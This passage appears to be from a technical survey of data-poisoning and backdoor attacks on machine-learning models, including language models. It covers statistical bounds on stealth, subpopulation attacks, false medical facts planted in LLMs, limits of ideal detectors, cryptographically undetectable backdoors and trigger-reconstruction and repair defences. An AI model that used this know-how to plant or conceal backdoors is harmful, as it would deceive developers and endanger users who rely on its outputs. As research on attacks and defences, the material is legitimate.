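| Share of poisons | Shift caused by the trigger | Real examples misclassified | Triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.05% | 10% |
| 1% | 4 | 0.08% | 80% |
| 1% | 6 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 20% | 2 | 4.5% | 62% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 20% | 6 | 0.06% | 99.7% |

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, prove general bounds with the same pattern. A large share of poisons harms clean accuracy, a small share weakens the backdoor, and a longer trigger helps with both. For a given length, the best direction is the one in which real examples thin out fastest. Their upper bound on the poisoned model's error on clean data is

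$$r^{cl}\le\frac{1}{1-\rho}\,r^{poi}+\frac{K}{(1-\rho)^{a}}\Big[\max_i h_i\big(\|\eta\|/4\big)\Big]^{a}$$

where $r^{poi}$ is the model's error on the poisoned mixture, which usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and $\|\eta\|$ is the length of the trigger. The term $h_i$ is the share of real examples in class $i$ that lie more than a quarter of that length from the class average, measured along the trigger. The constants $K$ and $a$ depend on the loss function. A lower bound depends on how densely real examples occupy the region where the trigger puts the poisons. If they are common there, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with unlimited data.

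For bell-shaped data that vary in every direction, the trigger's length must grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. A clean model's error typically falls as a power of $n$, while the tail of a bell curve shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance from the center, so the two shrink at the same rate only if the squared distance grows like $\ln n$. Going from 10,000 to a million examples therefore lengthens the trigger by only about 22%. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger along it succeeds. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why invisible triggers work on photographs, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values.

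These results need some caution because the attack counts as successful if the poisoned model's error stays within any constant multiple of the clean model's error as the data grow. Peinemann and colleagues object that the constant could be very large. A backdoor that doubled the error from 5% to 10% would meet the definition, but most users would notice the increase.

The experiments suggest that hiding the trigger can reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a patch with a pixel value of 15 (out of 255) gave 90% clean accuracy and 87% attack success. Raising the value to 30 increased clean accuracy to 93% and attack success to 99%. A faint patch makes poisoned images look more like clean ones, so the network has more trouble telling them apart.

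### What chance hides on a test set

A measured accuracy varies with the choice of test examples. For a model with true accuracy $p$ and $N$ test examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times0.05}{10{,}000}}\approx0.0022$$

for 95% accuracy on 10,000 examples, or 0.22 percentage points. A drop of 0.1 points is less than half of that, so the user can't tell it from luck. It would take about 190,000 test examples to make a drop of 0.1 points as large as two standard errors. Even then, the user would have to know the accuracy of an honest model almost exactly, and two honest training runs with different random starting parameters rarely score the same.

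An attacker can do a lot of damage on a small share of inputs while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose poisoning raises the error rate from 5% to 55% on the 1% of inputs that involve certain people or products, and leaves it at 5% elsewhere. The model is now wrong more often than right on those inputs, but overall accuracy falls only from 95% to 94.5%. On 10,000 test examples, the number of mistakes rises from about 500 to about 550, when chance alone would typically move it by about 22. A careful user might become suspicious, but many would accept the lower score.

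### Damaging one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks in which the attacker picks a group of similar inputs and tries to raise the model's error on that group without raising it elsewhere. The rise within the group is the target damage, and any rise outside it is the collateral damage. If the group contains one input, this is a targeted attack, and if it contains all inputs, it is an availability attack. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, and the model gives wrong answers even for members of the group that the attacker has never seen.

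The attacker in these experiments did not know the victim's training examples but had a separate sample of similar data. The attacker chose a group either by known characteristics, such as age and race, or by training a network on this sample and clustering the examples by the network's internal activations. Clustering nearly always worked better. The attacker then gave examples from the chosen group the same wrong label and added them to the training set.

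On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 clean training pictures, 126 poisons raised the error on one group by 74 points. In a model that classified face photographs by gender, 29 poisons raised the error on one group by 50 points. These are the worst cases, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) confirms that groups in a census dataset differ widely in vulnerability, even to stronger attacks. When the number of poisons equalled the size of the group, the error on the five most damaged CIFAR-10 groups rose by 61.6 points on average, while accuracy on all other pictures fell by an average of 1.3 points.

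That collateral damage is more likely to reveal the attack than the damage to the group. Each of those groups made up about 0.7% of the data, so the 61.6-point drop lowers overall accuracy by less than half a point. The collateral damage brings the total loss to about 1.7 points, or five standard errors on a test set of 10,000 pictures. Attacks on film reviews were harder to notice. With twice as many poisons as group members, accuracy fell by an average of 30.3 points in the five most affected groups and by at most 1 point on other reviews.

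These attacks stay within the cap on lost accuracy, but their labels don't look correct, so an annotator who read the poisons could reject them. Jagielski and colleagues also tried the clean-label method from *Witches' Brew* on sets of 30 pictures. It fooled the network on 13.4% of the pictures when they came from one cluster and 7.2% when they came from anywhere in a class. Clustering helps, but the attack is still much weaker when labels must be correct. Attackers also do worse when they guess the victim's architecture wrong. When the attacker formed the groups with a different network, the typical target damage on CIFAR-10 was 15 to 16 points.

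Some learning algorithms have no purely automatic defence. Jagielski and colleagues consider models that decide group by group, as nearest-neighbour classifiers do. If a group has 50 real members and the attacker adds 50 similar examples with another label, the algorithm has no basis for telling which set is real. If the smallest group makes up a share $w$ of $n$ examples, fewer than $2wn$ poisoned examples are enough for the attack to succeed with probability at least $1-e^{-wn/2}$. With 50,000 examples and a group of 0.1%, fewer than 100 poisoned examples are almost certain to be enough.

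Real models were less fragile than the theorem implies, and no group fell to 0% accuracy even with twice as many poisons as members. But existing filters were poor at separating poisons from clean data. Against one attack on the face data, a method that clusters activations removed every poison, but it also removed many clean pictures, for a total of 25.7% of the training set. Damage to the target group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. TRIM removed nearly all the damage for some groups and none for others. In a small artificial example, it deleted the real data instead of the poisons because the model already fitted the poisons better.

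### Language models have no single accuracy

No single score measures how well a model writes free text, so Fendley and colleagues replace clean accuracy with "clean performance", which researchers have measured by perplexity, overlap between generated and reference summaries, and shifts in political bias. They note that it generally gets worse as the poison rate rises. An attacker only has to protect the measures that the developer checks, and a developer who checks only fluency learns little about whether the model's claims are true.

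This matters when the poisoned data contains false medical facts. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) put false medical information into a popular training dataset for language models. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, quotes the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann as saying that such models rely heavily on unverified data.

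Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to finding this kind of damage. If three questions on a 1,000-question medical exam concern the drug the attacker lied about, getting all three wrong lowers the score by 0.3 points, while the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 1.3 points. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a related experiment that changed a model directly instead of its data. Altering 1.1% of the model's weights was enough to insert false biomedical facts, which the researchers validated on a set of 1,025, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. The experiment shows that a model can contain false facts and still score normally, though not how much poisoned text an attacker would need.

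*Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press account of the study by Alber and colleagues, calls for validation beyond conventional benchmarks and proposes biomedical knowledge graphs. These are databases of facts stored as links, for example between a drug and the diseases it treats. Software can compare a model's statements with these links before a patient or doctor relies on those statements. The check works on the model's answers, however innocent the poisoned text looked. But a missing link may only mean that nobody has entered the fact, and a graph is little use against misleading advice that contains no false statement.

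### Tests that leave less room

Developers can make it harder for an attacker to add errors unnoticed by testing groups of inputs separately. Suppose a developer splits 10,000 test examples into 100 groups of 100, and an unpoisoned model has a 5% error rate in each. By chance, only about one group in 7,000 would have 15 or more errors. If the developer investigates any group with at least 15 errors, an attacker who targets one group, or 1% of inputs, can raise its error rate by about 10 points instead of 50 before triggering an investigation.

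The developer's groups have to resemble the attacker's. If the 100 damaged examples are spread evenly over ten of the developer's groups, each shows about 10 errors instead of 5, and about three in every 100 unaffected groups would have at least that many errors by chance. Clustering the test set by the model's activations, as the attackers did, should give a better match than categories such as age or product type. Groups also differ in difficulty, so the developer needs an earlier model for comparison.

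Comparing two models on the same test examples also reduces noise. Suppose an old and a new model each get 50 examples right that the other gets wrong, and poisoning makes the new model fail on 50 more that the old one gets right. The old model now wins on 100 examples and the new one on 50, a difference of about four standard errors. Comparing the new score with a known accuracy gave about two. But if both models learned from the same poisoned source, the comparison may show no difference.

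The labels on the test set must come from a source the attacker can't reach. If a developer sets aside a random part of the poisoned data for testing, and a group contains as many poisons as real examples, about half of the group's test labels are wrong. A poisoned model that always gives the attacker's answer and a model that always gives the correct answer then both score about 50% on the group. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set as a possible way around their impossibility result, though it requires some knowledge of which groups an attacker might choose.

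More or better clean examples do not help against a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. If developers can guess what kind of trigger to allow for, they can run adversarial training and watch its loss. They can also search the finished model for a trigger.

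## What can be hidden in principle

The attacks in the earlier sections beat particular checks, but a better check might have caught them. The strongest possible detector would have unlimited computing power and know exactly what clean data and the attacker's poisons look like. If even this detector cannot tell a poisoned dataset from a clean one, no filter, reviewer or audit can.

### The best possible detector

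Suppose that every clean example is an independent draw from a probability distribution $P$, and every poison is an independent draw from a distribution $Q$ that the attacker chooses. The examples in a poisoned dataset then come from the mixture

$$R=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q$$

where ε is the poison rate. (In this section, ε never means the perturbation budget.) The detector sees $n$ examples, which come either all from $P$ or all from $R$, and has to say which.

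How well it can do depends on the total variation between the two distributions over whole datasets, written $R^n$ and $P^n$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At 0 the detector can only guess, and at 1 it is always right. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, show that a detector that meets clean and poisoned datasets equally often is right with probability at most

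$$\frac12+\frac12\,\mathrm{TV}(R^n,P^n)$$

and that comparing how likely the data are under each distribution achieves this limit.

Total variation is hard to compute for large datasets, but the chi-square distance puts a ceiling on it:

$$\chi^2(Q,P)=\sum_x\frac{(Q(x)-P(x))^2}{P(x)}$$

The distance is large when the attacker uses examples that are rare in clean data. Since $R-P=\varepsilon(Q-P)$, the distance between the mixture and $P$ is $\varepsilon^2\chi^2(Q,P)$. One plus this distance equals the sum of $R(x)^2/P(x)$ over all $x$, and for independent draws such sums multiply. Therefore

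$$1+\chi^2(R^n,P^n)=\big(1+\varepsilon^2\chi^2(Q,P)\big)^n$$

Total variation is half the sum of $|R^n-P^n|$ over all possible datasets, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is at most half the square root of the chi-square distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(R^n,P^n)\le\frac12\sqrt{\big(1+\varepsilon^2\chi^2(Q,P)\big)^n-1}\approx\frac12\sqrt{e^{\,n\varepsilon^2\chi^2(Q,P)}-1}$$

With $m$ poisons, $\varepsilon = m/n$, so the exponent $n\varepsilon^2$ equals $m^2/n$. A fixed number of poisons therefore gets harder to detect as the dataset grows. With a fixed poison rate, the exponent grows with $n$, so a larger dataset gives the detector more evidence.

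In the invented collection of a billion web documents with 250 poisons, χ² is 1,000 if roughly one clean document in 1,000 is about gardening and the poisons look like ordinary gardening documents. The exponent is then 62,500 / 1,000,000,000 × 1,000 = 0.0625, so total variation is at most about 0.13, and the best possible detector is right at most 56% of the time. The 250 poisons are hard to detect because the number of gardening documents, about a million, would vary by about 1,000 by chance anyway.

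If the collection has only a million documents, the exponent is 62.5 and the formula gives a number far above 1. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. In this case the defender can detect the poisoning by counting, because they expect about 1,000 gardening documents, give or take 32, and find 1,250.

A string that never occurs in clean data makes χ² infinite, because $P(x)$ is zero where $Q(x)$ is not. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a nonsense trigger stays hidden from a defender who knows $P$, since that defender can flag any string with zero probability. Real defenders do not know $P$, and new misspellings, product codes and scraps of software appear on the web all the time, so a string that nobody has seen before is only weak evidence of poisoning.

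### Poisons that work leave a trace

The same bound limits what well-hidden poisons can achieve. A trained model depends only on its training data and on random choices during training, so it cannot reveal more about whether somebody poisoned the data than the data themselves do. Let $a$ be the probability that the backdoor works in a model trained on clean data, and $b$ the probability that it works after poisoning. A detector that knows the trigger could train a model, try the trigger, and answer "poisoned" if it works. This detector cannot beat the best one, so

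$$b-a\le\mathrm{TV}(R^n,P^n)$$

In the gardening example, the 250 poisoned documents can raise the chance of a working backdoor by at most 13 percentage points, because the model also learns from a million ordinary documents of the same kind.

For 250 poisons among a billion documents to raise an attack's chance of success from zero to 90%, the χ² divergence of the poisons from the clean documents must be at least about 23,000, so an attacker who imitates one kind of clean document must choose a kind that makes up no more than about one in 23,000 of them. Text like the gibberish poisons of Souly and colleagues is surely far rarer than that among clean documents. Their finding that a few hundred poisons are enough at any dataset size therefore does not mean that working attacks become invisible to an ideal detector as datasets grow.

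A real defender does not know the trigger and has to search for it. At a χ² of 23,000, about 43,500 of the billion documents are clean ones of the kind the attacker chose, and adding 250 poisoned ones raises that count by only 1.2 standard deviations. If the defender counted a million unrelated properties of the documents, about 115,000 of the counts would be at least that far above expectation by chance.

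A working backdoor probably stands out more than this minimum, because every ordinary use of the trigger trains the model toward the normal response. If the poisons have to match the ordinary uses in number, and there are 250 of each, the trigger's count is 16 standard deviations too high, which would be conspicuous even among a billion properties. But the defender still needs to know $P$ and to think of counting the right property, which is difficult when the trigger is a style or a topic.

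### Triggers that look like natural features

For photographs, nobody can write down $P$. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the clean data, a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But a photograph of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", is also a plausible clean training example.

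An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". They cite earlier work that found the same effect with deer antlers on CIFAR-10.

Even an ideal detector fails on the tennis ball example, because the poison rate is zero and there is no poisoning to find. The hat attack, by contrast, goes undetected only because the defender doesn't know how often cats wear hats in untampered ImageNet. A defender who knew this could notice the surplus.

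Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, and they list the common ones:

| What the defence assumes | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons form a separate group in the network's activations | The attacker designs poisons that mix with the clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a particular shape | The attacker uses a larger object that looks natural, such as a hat |
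| Poisons do not help the model classify clean examples | The attacker uses correctly labelled poisons |
| Features shared by many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Real datasets also depend on rare features, so the guarantee covers few poisons |

They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they take a yes-or-no feature, such as "contains a red square", and write $g(k)$ for the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. For a backdoor, a higher output means a stronger preference for the attacker's label. The strength of the feature is

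$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

or how much one more such example changes the model. An effective backdoor takes the output from low without poisons to high with them, so it has to rise steeply somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues argue, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and a defence would have no reason to pick out the trigger instead.

The weak point is the word "somewhere", because the defence measures strength at only one value of $k$. For each of eight attacks, all versions of BadNets or of Turner and colleagues' clean-label method, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They used the models to estimate how much each training image affects the models' output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another.

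The assumption held for seven attacks. In the eighth, 5% of the pictures had a trigger and a wrong label. Half of these poisons were enough to produce the full effect, so adding more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the failure by comparing their scores with the true list of poisons, which a defender would not have.

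They then deleted the 10% of pictures with the highest scores, or 20% for the attack that had caused trouble, and retrained. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 83% to 85% for all eight attacks, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An earlier defence called ISPL did slightly better on six attacks but much worse on one with correct labels (71%, against 85%). None of the eight attacks used a natural trigger such as the hats, so the experiments do not test the defence on the kind of attack that motivated it.

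### No detector for every attack

Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector could work against all attacks. They rank detectors by the information they have. The weakest has only the trained model and some clean examples. The next has the training data instead of the model, and the one after that also knows $P$. The strongest knows $Q$ as well, like the ideal detector above. Each can do at least as well as the one before it, so if detection fails with knowledge of $P$, it also fails with less information.

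Their main result concerns a detector that knows $P$ but not $Q$. It has to work for every $P$ and for every $Q$ whose total variation from $P$ is at least $1-\beta$. They set β to 0.001 in their calculations, so the poisons are drastically different from the clean data. If there are infinitely many possible examples, no such detector beats guessing in the worst case. If there are $K$ possible examples, then, ignoring rounding, the error rate α satisfies

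$$\alpha\ge\frac12\exp\!\left(\frac{-n^2}{\beta K-n}\right)$$

The proof is a version of the birthday problem. Suppose $P$ is uniform over a trillion possible examples. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and takes all poisons from that list. To a detector without the list, each poison looks like one more random example. The only clue is that poisons repeat more often than clean examples would. Even if all 10,000 examples in a dataset are poisons, the expected number of repeated pairs is only 0.05, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 45%.

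For an error rate of 10%, this bound requires about 60 examples for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and more than 100,000 for a table of heart-disease patients. For CIFAR-10, it requires more than $10^{3697}$ images, far more than anyone could collect.

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the theorem does not require the attack to work. The poisons in its proof are very well hidden but ineffective. A model trained on the 10,000 examples cannot learn the secret list either. If no example repeats, nothing in its training would make it treat the rest of the billion differently from other inputs.

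Pichler and colleagues built a small example of a harmful attack that evades detection, using 150 points, half of them poisons with wrong labels. The detector projects the points onto a single direction and runs a standard statistical test on their positions. An attacker who knew the direction moved the poisons so that their positions along it looked normal. The attack changed the classifier's decision boundary without triggering the test. But in the perpendicular direction, the average poison lies about seven standard deviations from where a clean point with its label should be, so a slightly better detector would have caught the attack. The example supports their more modest conclusion that defenders have to consider what the attacker might do.

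Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection becomes possible when there are few possible examples. If only ten different examples exist, a dataset of 2.7 million is enough to detect a 1% poison rate with 10% error. Halving the poison rate quadruples the required dataset size, because the requirement depends on $n\varepsilon^2$, as the chi-square bound does. Pichler and colleagues stress that their impossibility result does not rule out detection in specific cases. They also criticise how researchers test defences, because almost all report results only for backdoored models and leave out how often the defence flags a clean one.

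### Detecting attacks that succeed

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a defender can detect any successful attack, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Its method, the Conformal Separability Test, requires a version of the dataset that the defender knows to be clean. The defender trains one model on that version and one on the suspect version, then gives both the same input.

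For each model, the test computes how unusual the input would be with each possible label, compared with reference examples, and lists the labels that are not too unusual. If the two models' lists have no label in common, the test flags the input. The paper calls an attack effective on a triggered input if the poisoned model's list contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's list does not contain it. The lists then have no label in common, so it follows almost directly from this definition that the test flags the input.

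At a threshold of 0.05, two independent datasets, neither of which depends on the order of its examples, are mathematically guaranteed to produce lists with no common label at most 9.75% of the time. This is a limit on the rate of false alarms, but the paper compares it with the rate of missed poisons. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since the suspect dataset is mostly a copy of the clean one.

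In experiments with a patch as the trigger and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the test missed 1.4% of 500 triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6% of 500 clean ones. At the lowest poison rate, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the test missed 48% of the triggered pictures. The paper gives that rate as 0.002%, or one picture in 50,000, but the researchers chose new pictures to poison in every pass through the data, so the model probably saw many more poisoned pictures than that. In the rerun of *Witches' Brew*, the test missed 9% of the attacked pictures, with 3% false alarms.

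The formal results of the three papers answer different questions:

| Work | What the defender has | What the attack has to achieve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | The training set, with no model of clean data | The trigger changes the model's answers | A trigger can look like a natural feature |
| Pichler and colleagues | The training set and exact knowledge of $P$ | Nothing, as long as the poisons differ from clean data | No detector works against every attack |
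| *Provably effective detection* | The training set, a clean version of it, and a triggered input | The two models disagree on that input | The test flags the input |

The important difference is the requirement that the attack succeed. This excludes the useless poisons in the birthday argument, and it agrees with the inequality above, in which a large rise in the chance of a working backdoor requires a large total variation. The clean version and the triggered input do not fully explain the difference, because Pichler and colleagues give their detector exact knowledge of $P$, which is better than a clean sample, and extend the theorem to detectors that judge a single test input.

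So the results do not conflict, though their claims are worded so broadly that they appear to. In practice, the main obstacle to using the Conformal Separability Test is finding a clean version of the dataset. A company that keeps a checked copy of its own dataset can test for later tampering, but a developer who scrapes the web for the first time has no clean version. The defender also needs a triggered input, so the test is most useful on inputs that arrive after deployment, when the attacker uses the backdoor. For a targeted attack like *Witches' Brew*, the only input that reveals anything is the target itself.

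The paper also acknowledges that its definition covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add new ones. It leaves open how much clean data the test needs and whether some poisons could have the same distribution as clean examples.

### Backdoors that leave the data alone

An attacker who trains the model can hide more than one who only supplies data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell applicants, for a fee, which small details of their applications to change to get approved.

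One construction adds a digital signature check to any classifier. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output. Nobody can produce a valid signature in a feasible time without the secret key, so testing has almost no chance of triggering the backdoor by luck. But someone who reads the model's parameters might recognise the signature check.

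Another construction resists even an auditor who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes features of the form

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

with random vectors $g_i$ and random offsets $b_i$, and then trains only the last layer. The attacker follows this procedure on honest data but chooses the random vectors so that a secret change to the input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of all the features, and therefore the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell these vectors from honest random ones unless it can also solve lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

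In the mixture model, the poison rate of this attack is zero, so no check on the data can detect it. A developer who trains in-house with trustworthy random numbers is safe from it. Unlike the chi-square bound, the guarantee holds only against detectors with limited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's own, so the key gives its owner no real advantage in fooling the model.

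Bogdanov and colleagues remove both limitations for a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that shrinks the input. The attacker changes only how the random numbers for that layer are generated. When the matrix shrinks the input enough, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is small, so even a detector with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. The attacker gets a secret vector that barely changes the model's output when added to any input. Honest models have such vectors too, but nobody can find them in a feasible amount of time. This backdoor is narrower than the one in the loan example because it lets the attacker make two different inputs produce nearly the same output, but not choose what that output is.

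*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to already trained models by changing their parameters directly. Pretrained models have no natural distribution to serve as the clean reference, so the paper compares backdoored models with clean models with random noise added to their parameters. Its guarantee therefore does not show that a backdoored model looks like an ordinarily trained one.

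Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that poisoning could not achieve this level of concealment, and cited spectral filters as evidence. That evidence is weak, since some poisons have passed those filters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a stronger argument, but only for backdoors in which a rule determines which inputs are triggers and the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples.

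If training on $m$ labelled examples teaches a model the rule, a defender with $m$ labelled examples can recover it by running the same training procedure. If nobody can learn the rule efficiently, the poisoned model cannot either, and the backdoor does not work. A secret key in the rule does not help the attacker, because the model has to learn the key's effect from the labels, just as the defender does.

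Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules of the same form with different secret keys. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was fully random, which makes the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

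The proof does not cover poisons whose inputs the attacker optimises using the secret, which probably excludes gradient-matching attacks such as *Sleeper Agent*. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that recovering the rule is a separate task from noticing that a backdoor exists. In practice, a defender may not see a triggered input until somebody has used the backdoor.

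## What happens when several requirements apply at once

An attacker usually faces more than one check. In the optimisation problem at the start, the poisons must therefore lie in all the feasible sets, and a poison that passes one check may fail another. The requirements usually conflict because disguising the poisons makes each one weaker, so the attacker adds more of them, and a larger number is easier to notice.

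A disguise may force the attacker to use ten times as many poisons, as clean labels did for film reviews in experiments by Zeng and colleagues. A reviewer who samples at random is then as likely to find one as before if the disguise fools that reviewer nine times out of ten. The increase is harder to offset against statistical detection, because the bound on the ideal detector depends on $m^2\chi^2/n$. With ten times as many poisons, the χ² distance between poisons and clean data has to fall to a hundredth of its previous value to keep the bound the same.

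### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

Many auditors receive a trained model and never see its training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave them a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The auditor picks one label and has software search for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer to almost any picture. A mask $M$, with values from 0 to 1, determines how much of each pixel the patch covers, and $T$ holds the patch's colours:

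$$x'=(1-M)\,x+M\,T,\qquad \min_{M,T}\;\sum_{x}\ell\big(y_t,f(x')\big)+\lambda\sum|M|$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ gives the patched picture $x'$ the chosen label $y_t$. The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets how strongly. A fully opaque 4-by-4 patch has size 16.

For an ordinary label, the patch usually has to be large, because it must overrule the real content of every picture. For the target label of a backdoor, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. The auditor repeats the search for every label and looks for one whose patch is unusually small, using

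$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{|s-\text{median size}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where $s$ is the patch size for one label and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. If the median size is 100, the MAD is 7.5 and one label needs a patch of only 16, that label's index is about 7.6. The method flags small patches with an index above 2.

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. In the four models that the researchers trained themselves, poisons made up 10% to 20% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker would use. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 labels would fall that far below the median by chance, although the clean version of this model produced no false alarms.

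The reconstructed patch can also differ a lot from the real trigger. In one face-recognition model, the trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found an equally effective patch of size 311 in another part of the picture.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found a more serious problem. On CIFAR-10, the search sometimes found a pattern that nobody had planted. For the label "airplane", it produced something that looked like an airplane, which would fool an honest model too. Their calibrated version first repairs a copy of the suspect model, then searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model give the attacker's label while the repaired copy still answers correctly. An airplane-shaped pattern should fool both models, whereas a planted trigger should fool only the suspect one. The anomaly score compares the two models' answers. (As printed, their algorithm subtracts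 the repaired copy's accuracy, which would give real triggers a low score, so the formula probably contains a mistake.)

### Detecting a backdoor and removing it

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that an attacker has to survive both detection and repair, and that researchers usually test only one. They define detection and repair each as a game, a fixed procedure with a score at the end.

In the detection game, the defender trains one model on data with $m$ poisons and another on an equal amount of clean data. The detector examines one of the two models, chosen at random, using a small set of trusted images, and classifies it as backdoored or clean. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a backdoored model gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the detector ranks every pair correctly.

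In the repair game, the defender trains on the poisoned data, then uses the trusted pictures to remove any backdoor. Lukas and Kerschbaum count a model as repaired if the attack success rate is at most 5% and clean accuracy falls by no more than 2 points. They call an attack robust if it survives repair. Fendley and colleagues call a similar property persistence and list it separately from stealth.

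The repair method retrains the model on the trusted pictures, keeping its parameters close to the old ones while pushing the internal representation of each class in a new direction. No trusted picture contains the trigger, so the representations of clean pictures should move and those of triggered pictures should stay behind, away from the target class.

On CIFAR-10, five dirty-label BadNets poisons gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection AUC of 0.56. With 20 poisons, success rose to 99% and the AUC to 0.80. Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested a clean-label version, which puts the same trigger on correctly labelled pictures of the target class. It needed 750 poisons for 60% success, and its AUC was 0.81. The correct labels would have hidden these poisons from an annotator, but the model was easier to detect than one poisoned by a dirty-label attack of similar strength.

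These AUCs are rough because each comes from ten backdoored and ten clean models, which gives a standard error of about 0.13, or 0.08 when averaged over three repeats. The difference between 0.56 and 0.81 is probably real, but a detector that guesses at random could easily score 0.56. An AUC of 0.80 is also far from reliable detection. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal variance, a detector with that AUC would catch about a third of the backdoored models while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones.

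The clean-label method by Turner and colleagues is an exception. With 500 poisons it reached 98% attack success and a detection AUC of 0.68, lower than the 0.76 for 50 BadNets poisons. The plain clean-label attack may therefore have exposed the model because it needed so many poisons. At least on CIFAR-10, a better trigger can hide the backdoor while keeping the labels correct.

On ImageNet, the attacks that worked well were easier to detect:

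| Attack | Labels | Attack success | Detection AUC | Success after repair with 1% trusted data | Success after repair with 2.5% trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Wrong | 97% | 0.97 | 20% | 4% |
| A-Blend | Wrong on some poisons | 56% | 0.95 | 44% | 5% |
| A-Patch | Wrong on some poisons | 75% | 1.00 | 48% | 3% |
| Turner and colleagues | Correct | 46% | 0.55 | 7% | 2% |
| Refool, which adds reflections | Correct | 74% | 1.00 | 3% | 1% |
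| WaNet | Correct | 20% | 0.63 | 2% | 1% |

The first three attacks used 4,000 poisons. The clean-label attacks used 500, and these were otherwise too weak to study, so Lukas and Kerschbaum showed the model their poisons 50 times as often as other pictures. Few attackers could arrange this, since removing duplicates would undo it. Turner and colleagues' attack was the least detectable that still worked reasonably well, and repair reduced its success from 46% to 7%.

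Lukas and Kerschbaum found no data-poisoning attack that was both robust and undetectable. They also designed an attack to beat their own defence, which splits the trigger into eight parts, puts one part in each poisoned sample, and combines several parts at test time. At least 35% of attacks still succeeded after repair, but the backdoor was easy to detect. Only an attacker who controlled the training process could make a backdoor both robust and hard to detect, with at least 75% success after repair and a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

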